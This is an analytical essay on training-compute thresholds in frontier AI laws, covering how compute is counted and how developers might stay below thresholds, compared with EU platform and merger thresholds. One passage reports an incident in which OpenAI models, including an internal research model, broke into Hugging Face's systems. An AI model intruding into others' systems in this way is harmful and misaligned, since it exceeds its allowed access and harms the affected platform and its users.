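# Thresholds for frontier AI obligations: how they are contested, avoided and outdated, with evidence from digital competition and merger law

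## What a threshold does in the law on AI models, platforms and mergers

A few laws place special duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Depending on the law, a developer may have to test its model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to an authority. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea all set a number for training compute to help determine which developers owe these duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A fixed number that decides whether a legal duty applies, without case-by-case judgment, is called a bright-line threshold.

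Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in roughly a year, and ten thousand would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

Thresholds of this kind are older than AI law. US merger law has used them since 1976 and EU merger law since 1989, and the EU built two laws on digital platforms around them in 2022. Companies under those laws have disputed the numbers and arranged their affairs to stay below the thresholds, which provides a record that the much newer AI laws lack.

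### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

A legislature that wants to control a risk can fix the boundary in advance with a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. It can also set a standard, such as a ban on dangerous driving, and leave an official or a court to judge each case later. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and only afterwards for a standard.

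A good rule is hard to write, because the legislature must decide where danger begins before it has seen most of the cases, but it is easy to apply, and a company can work out its own position without asking anyone. Under a standard, the work comes later and is repeated, since each case needs evidence, expert opinion and time, and the company may not know whether it is covered until the decision arrives. A rule errs predictably, in cases where the number is a poor measure of the danger. A standard can get those cases right, though two officials may judge the same facts differently.

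Lawyers often defend rules on the ground that deciding thousands of similar cases from scratch each year wastes effort. That argument suits mergers but is weaker for frontier AI, where few companies can afford the largest training runs and an authority could conceivably examine each of them. The better argument for rules in frontier AI is that some duties, such as protecting a model from theft, matter during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

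Suppose a town wants to inspect the restaurants most likely to cause food poisoning. It does not know which they are, so it inspects every restaurant with more than 50 seats. The seat count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing the town wants to control. If 30 restaurants have risky kitchens and the town inspects 30 restaurants, of which only 20 are risky, it makes 10 needless inspections (over-inclusion) and misses 10 risky kitchens (under-inclusion). If the town raises the threshold to 80 seats, it might inspect 12 restaurants, 10 of them risky. Needless inspections would fall from 10 to 2, but the number of risky kitchens missed would double to 20. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the town needs a better proxy or a second, closer look at some of the restaurants.

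### How much of the decision the number carries

The most direct use of a threshold is to trigger a duty outright. Under California's law, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". This status does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so proving the model harmless would not change it, and a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law even if its model turns out to be dangerous.

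A threshold can also create a rebuttable presumption, which holds unless the company shows otherwise. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can argue that it does not.

In merger control, the parties to a deal above the threshold must report it and wait while an authority reviews it. Crossing the threshold does not make the deal unlawful or even suspect. Heim and Koessler find the same arrangement in US environmental regulation, where the Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only after the concentration of a contaminant crosses a set level.

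These uses can overlap within one law. Under the AI Act, a developer can contest the presumption about its model's capability, but its duty to notify the authority arises as soon as the model meets the threshold. The effect of an error depends on how the threshold is used. If it only starts a review, wrongly including a case leads to a filing and some delay. If it triggers the full set of duties with no way out, the developer of a harmless model must meet them until someone amends the law. Neither a right of rebuttal nor a later review helps when a threshold wrongly excludes a case, because the case never reaches the authority unless the authority has a separate power to call it in.

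### The AI thresholds and the duties behind them

The figure of 10^26 comes from a US executive order that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and share the results of adversarial safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in state law.

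The EU chose a figure ten times lower, 10^25 FLOP, which was still in the AI Act on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, becomes a "model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model above the threshold has them. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the figure.

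According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider (the company that places a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it current. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers in the tier must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties, but they lose those exemptions once a model enters this tier.

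A lower threshold helps identify general-purpose models, which carry lighter duties on documentation and copyright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model will normally count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indicative criterion in non-binding guidelines, so a model below it may still count, and one above it may not if it lacks generality.

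The systemic-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information or access to a model, require risk mitigation, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, gives €15 million as the alternative ceiling on fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

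California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. The statute's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A frontier developer whose group had annual revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

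The revenue test reflects a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. To spare small firms, the legislature knowingly accepted that the test would leave out some models that could prove dangerous. In the findings at the start of the statute, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

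The bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version adopted California's definition of a covered model instead. The amendment also copied California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

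The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. California has no comparable registration requirement, so a developer there decides for itself whether it meets the definition.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout its life cycle, maintain arrangements for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

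| Law | Figure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; mitigate systemic risks; report incidents; cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency reports; incident reports; for large developers, a published risk framework |
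| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | For large developers, a disclosure statement and a published risk framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | In force since 22 January 2026 | Manage risks over the life cycle; handle incidents; report to the ministry |

The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing one requires valid federal law and usually a court to apply it. The states have carried on. American Enterprise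 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois in October as a third state with a frontier AI law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the Illinois law starts in 2027. New York opened registration in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later.

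### The comparison laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 aims to keep the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies the Commission designates because they control an important gateway between businesses and consumers. Article 3 presumes that a company qualifies if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these figures has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can use its notification to try to rebut the presumption.

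The Digital Services Act, also from 2022, deals with illegal content and other harms that spread online. Its strictest tier covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission designates those above the threshold, and four months later they must begin to assess and mitigate the systemic risks their services create. Heim and Koessler cite this law as a precedent for compute thresholds because the user threshold determines which services must examine their risks, while the remedies depend on what they find. Article 33 contains no right to argue that a service above 45 million users is harmless, which is an important difference from the Digital Markets Act.

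The EU Merger Regulation decides which mergers the Commission reviews and which it leaves to national authorities. Its main test requires the merging companies to have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to each have more than €250 million in the EU. But the deal stays with a national authority if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same country. An alternative test with lower figures catches deals that span at least three member states. Companies must notify the Commission of a deal it reviews and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The Commission separately applies a standard to decide whether the merger harms competition.

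In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 mainly uses the value of a deal to determine whether it must be reported. The statute sets a basic figure of $50 million, which the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year in line with gross national product; it was $126.4 million in 2025. A deal above a second, higher figure must be reported whatever the size of the parties. For deals between the two figures, the parties' sales and assets also matter. The buyer and target must both file with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days before closing.

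### Why legislators chose compute

Turnover and user numbers come from a company's ordinary records and relate fairly directly to market power or reach. Training compute relates less directly to risk. Heim and Koessler describe the link in three steps: more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the last depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but they support using it because a regulator needs some way to pick out a few models for closer study, and they argue that every alternative would do this worse.

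One argument for compute thresholds is that compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or infer it from records of hardware use. It is a single quantity, whereas capability tests come in many kinds and soon go out of date. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

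Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before they begin, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and they plan them closely. A law can therefore impose duties during training, when the model could already be stolen. The number of users, which both EU platform laws measure, is not available until a model is released. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

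The argument most relevant to avoidance is that developers cannot easily cut compute without losing capability. A company could train a model to score badly on a particular benchmark and keep most of its real abilities, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker and, on the whole, less risky model. Methods do improve, though, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They class this as natural progress, not circumvention. A company choosing its training methods may find that distinction hard to see, since the same improvement makes the model cheaper and can keep it below the threshold.

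Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. They exclude staff and earlier experiments, and make what they call an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices. Choosing between the two thresholds also meant choosing whether to risk covering too many models or too few. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covered several existing models, while no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26.

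Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. In their view, compute should determine who has to notify, test and report, and the test results should determine which safeguards are necessary. The 2023 executive order fits this principle well. SB 53 fits it too, because it uses compute and revenue to select developers, who must then define in their own frameworks the capability levels that call for mitigation. The AI Act is a harder case because it attaches risk mitigation and cybersecurity duties directly to the tier. Heim and Koessler reconcile it with their principle by relying on the Act's codes of practice to vary the safeguards with test results, and on the provider's right to argue that its model should not be in the tier.

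The whole case depends on two people getting roughly the same number when they measure the compute used in the same training run. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring it. They thought the details unimportant while the compute used to train leading models was growing fourfold every year, but they disagreed with the AI Act on a larger point, whether to count compute used to improve a model after its main training run.

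## How training compute is counted and what falls outside the count

Developers estimate a model's training compute either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods and specify what counts towards the total. The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

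### Estimating compute from hardware or architecture

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

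Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days, or about 3.02 million seconds. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for this chip. At 40% utilisation, the total is 10,000 × (3.02 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

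The architecture method multiplies the number of passes the training data makes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a large language model of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or fragment of a word), this comes to roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, to train, which is under the threshold.

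Small differences could reverse both results. If the H100s in the first example reached 33% utilisation instead of 40%, the true total would be 9.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the developer in the second example decided during training to use 17 trillion tokens, the total would rise to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold.

Using the wrong formula can distort a compute estimate more than entering a wrong input. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process any given token. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, and 20 trillion training tokens, the full parameter count gives 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The active count gives 4.8 × 10^24, which is closer to what the chips perform. Numerical precision is another source of error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an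 H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit peak speed will therefore report about half the true total.

The European Commission allows for some of this. A provider may use any method as long as the estimate is, in its best judgment, accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. With a 30% margin either way, an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 means the true total could be above or below the threshold. Both examples above fall in that range. The guidelines do not require a provider to add the margin to its estimate before comparing it with the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify.

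The provider's good faith is important because outsiders have little means of checking its count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. The Commission can now demand the records behind an estimate, but it would first need a reason to do so.

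### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the main run on a very large body of general data), synthetic data generation (using other AI models to produce training material) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data).

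The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to count and what to exclude, and warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
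| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No |
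| Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though it calls this an extreme case. A model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same proportion of private synthetic data would reach 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

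The exclusions leave developers some room for judgment. A developer need not count the compute used in a synthetic data experiment that fails and whose results it discards, but it must count the compute used to generate discarded samples in a successful one. If a project produces a little useful data and a lot of waste, the developer has to decide how much of the compute to exclude as a failed experiment.

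The European Commission expects providers to make their first estimate before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must state the figure to two significant digits and explain its method. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use during and after training.

The duty continues after release because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) the following year, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. A provider could object that recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment". No court has yet confirmed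 the Commission's reading, but it makes more practical sense, since otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by releasing a model early and doing the rest of the training later.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, but this is weak evidence that the Commission has revised them. The law firm describes the same indicative threshold of 10^23 as the original text, and the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has separately published answers to frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these answers cover compute thresholds and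 how responsibility is divided when one company modifies another's model.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies build on models that others have trained. Under the AI Act, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Treating every modifier as a provider would attach the duties of a full model to thousands of small adaptations, while exempting them all would let a company heavily retrain a finished model without taking on any obligations.

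Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it in the systemic-risk tier. One third of that compute is 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP stays well below that figure and does not become a provider, but a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP does. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the tier's full duties.

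Modifiers often do not know how much compute went into the original model. If they cannot find out or estimate it, the European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 when it is an ordinary general-purpose model. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 to modify the model in the example would therefore fall under the rule only if it could not find out or estimate the original total.

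The Commission chose a relative measure because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A fixed threshold would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and it calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

The rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the finished model has used 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider, and the first does not have to count work that someone else did independently. The same can happen with any original above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a series of modifications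 by different companies, each below a third. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly, but it would have to base that finding on capabilities or risk.

Before the guidelines appeared, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed that US regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one modification or several. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. Using published data on how prediction error falls as compute grows, they calculated that reducing the error by 2%, enough to stand out from random variation, takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). The Commission's threshold is more than twice as high. It rests on the expectation that modifications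 of that size will bring a significant change, and the guidelines include no comparable calculation. However, the 2% improvement behind the 15% figure may make no difference to how dangerous a model is.

### How California counts

President Biden's 2023 executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning separately. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered a new model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as not counting fine-tuning if the original model was below the threshold, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune would have stayed outside the law.

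Under SB 53, total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The model in the last example would total 1.2 × 10^26 operations and count as a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

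California's definition is much shorter than the Commission's guidelines, with no list of exclusions, no permitted margin of error and no counterpart to the one-third rule. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. It also does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 to generate private training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, but under SB 53 the developer could argue that it is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold. A company that operates in both California and the EU may therefore need two totals for one model.

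SB 53 is stricter about revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue is therefore over the threshold if it belongs to a group with $2 billion, and moving it into a separate subsidiary would not change that.

### Distilled models and compute spent in use

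A developer can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but the Commission does not count that compute toward the smaller model's total. It does count the compute used to run the larger model to produce private training data. If the larger model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the smaller took 6 × 10^24, the smaller model stays below the 10^25 threshold.

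Epoch AI argues, in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that this omission makes compute a worse guide to capability. It gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from and took about 3% of the compute. Google DeepMind has an interest in how regulators measure its models, but the point is hard to dispute. Companies distil models mainly because small models are cheaper and faster to run, so distillation would be common even without a threshold.

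There is also a case for the exclusion, because developers can derive dozens of small models from one large one. Counting the large model's full training compute toward each would put all of them in the strictest tier, including some that retain little of its ability. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators instead allow for reuse of an existing model cutting the compute a developer needs by up to about tenfold. This allowance would be difficult to apply, because the reductions they cite range from 60% in one set of experiments to fiftyfold in another.

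The exclusion may be less useful to a provider that distils its own model. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. It could treat a small version of a provider's own systemic-risk model as a later stage of the original, which would mean the small version is already in the systemic-risk tier. The gap is clearer when a different company distils the model.

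Even counted compute can be a misleading measure of capability, because the rules give every operation the same weight. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Part of the gain came from the additional compute o1 used to reason before answering, which no current threshold counts.

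A model uses compute each time it answers, and using more per answer can make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can typically reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the same ratio with an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. It finds that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on compute at the time of use.

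Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider the compute used to run a model, but it is hard to see how a threshold could include it. Unlike a training budget, the compute used for each answer can vary from one query to the next, depending on the customer, the task and the price. Someone who downloads an open model can also increase it without the developer's knowledge. The EU counts compute from running a model only when the output becomes private training data, because it is then part of a budget that the developer controls.

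### Split work and anti-circumvention rules

A company might also try to stay below a threshold by dividing the work. The European Commission's definition of a provider prevents the simpler ways of doing this. If one company has another develop a model on its behalf and then markets it, the first company is the provider and must count the contractor's compute. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it must count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

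Developers also cannot easily avoid the obligations by being based outside the EU. When a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a company that builds it into a product for the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the company that brings the product into the EU becomes the provider instead.

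These rules deal with particular arrangements, and the Digital Markets Act adds a general rule against circumvention. Article 13 forbids a company to divide its platform services, by contractual, commercial or technical means, to circumvent the Act's quantitative thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper, and it can demand information from a company it suspects. The article also bars existing gatekeepers from undermining their duties, for instance through the design of their interfaces. Merger law also has rules against splitting a deal into smaller ones.

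The AI Act has no equivalent rule for training compute. A rule modelled on Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act would help most where unrelated companies coordinate a series of modifications, each using less than a third of the original model's training compute. It would do less about distillation or using more compute per answer, because it would ban only conduct intended to avoid the threshold. A company that distils a model can truthfully say it wanted lower running costs, and an authority would struggle to prove that avoiding the threshold was the reason.

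One sign that developers are already steering below the thresholds would be an unusual number of models just under 10^25 or 10^26. Such bunching is plausible, but no data support it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the EU's threshold gives providers a reason to optimise their models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Her warning is a prediction based on incentives, not on a count of models, and Epoch AI's essay on the weaknesses of compute thresholds does not provide a count either.

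It would also be hard to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. They also noted that developers do not publish compute figures for many models. With so few cases, a handful of models just below a threshold could easily be there by chance. An error of 30% in each estimate would also blur any cluster.

### Models kept for internal use

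The largest unsettled question concerns models that a company trains and uses but has not released. Models are commonly used this way for at least part of their lives. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies increasingly use unreleased models to help develop their successors.

A company that uses a model only internally has a good argument, based on the text of the AI Act, that the Act imposes no duties on it. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models "on the market", and its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. Under this reading, the Act would not cover a model kept inside the company, even if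 its training compute were many times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Pistillo gives two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business, though he accepts that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that under Recital 97 a company's model also counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. A model that does useful work inside a company usually needs tools, data and permissions, so it is normally part of such a system. He still considers the question open.

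The European Commission takes a middle position. It regards a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that handles customers' requests behind the scenes would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes code for the next model would qualify. The provider could call that research, while an authority could answer that the research is essential to the product the provider sells. The timing adds to the difficulty, because the Commission expects a notification before pre-training begins, when the provider may not have decided whether to release the model.

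The question gained practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that providers had to report this incident under the Act but may not have to report future ones.

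Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, focused on systemic risk, to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described lab incidents as the first test of the EU's enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

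California avoids much of this uncertainty because its definition depends on training, not sale, and its duties for large frontier developers extend to internal use. But Huxiu observes that the main disclosure duties in US state laws begin at deployment. The public may therefore learn little about a model that its developer never releases.

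## Capability as the threshold

Under the AI Act, a model's training compute only supports a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A regulator that could measure capabilities directly would worry less about distillation or extra compute per answer, because a test result reflects a model's abilities however the developer obtained them.

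### Relative and absolute thresholds

The Act's relative definition compares a model with other models and doesn't refer to any particular ability or harm. A model can meet it one year and fall short the next without changing, because competitors have overtaken it. At least one model will always meet it, even if every model on the market is harmless. The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, so the tier could have only one member at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider relative definition that covers any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

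AI companies' own safety frameworks often use absolute thresholds, which describe a level of ability that any number of models could reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, gives several examples from the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In AI research, High means the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. For a biology test about fixing failed laboratory procedures, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates.

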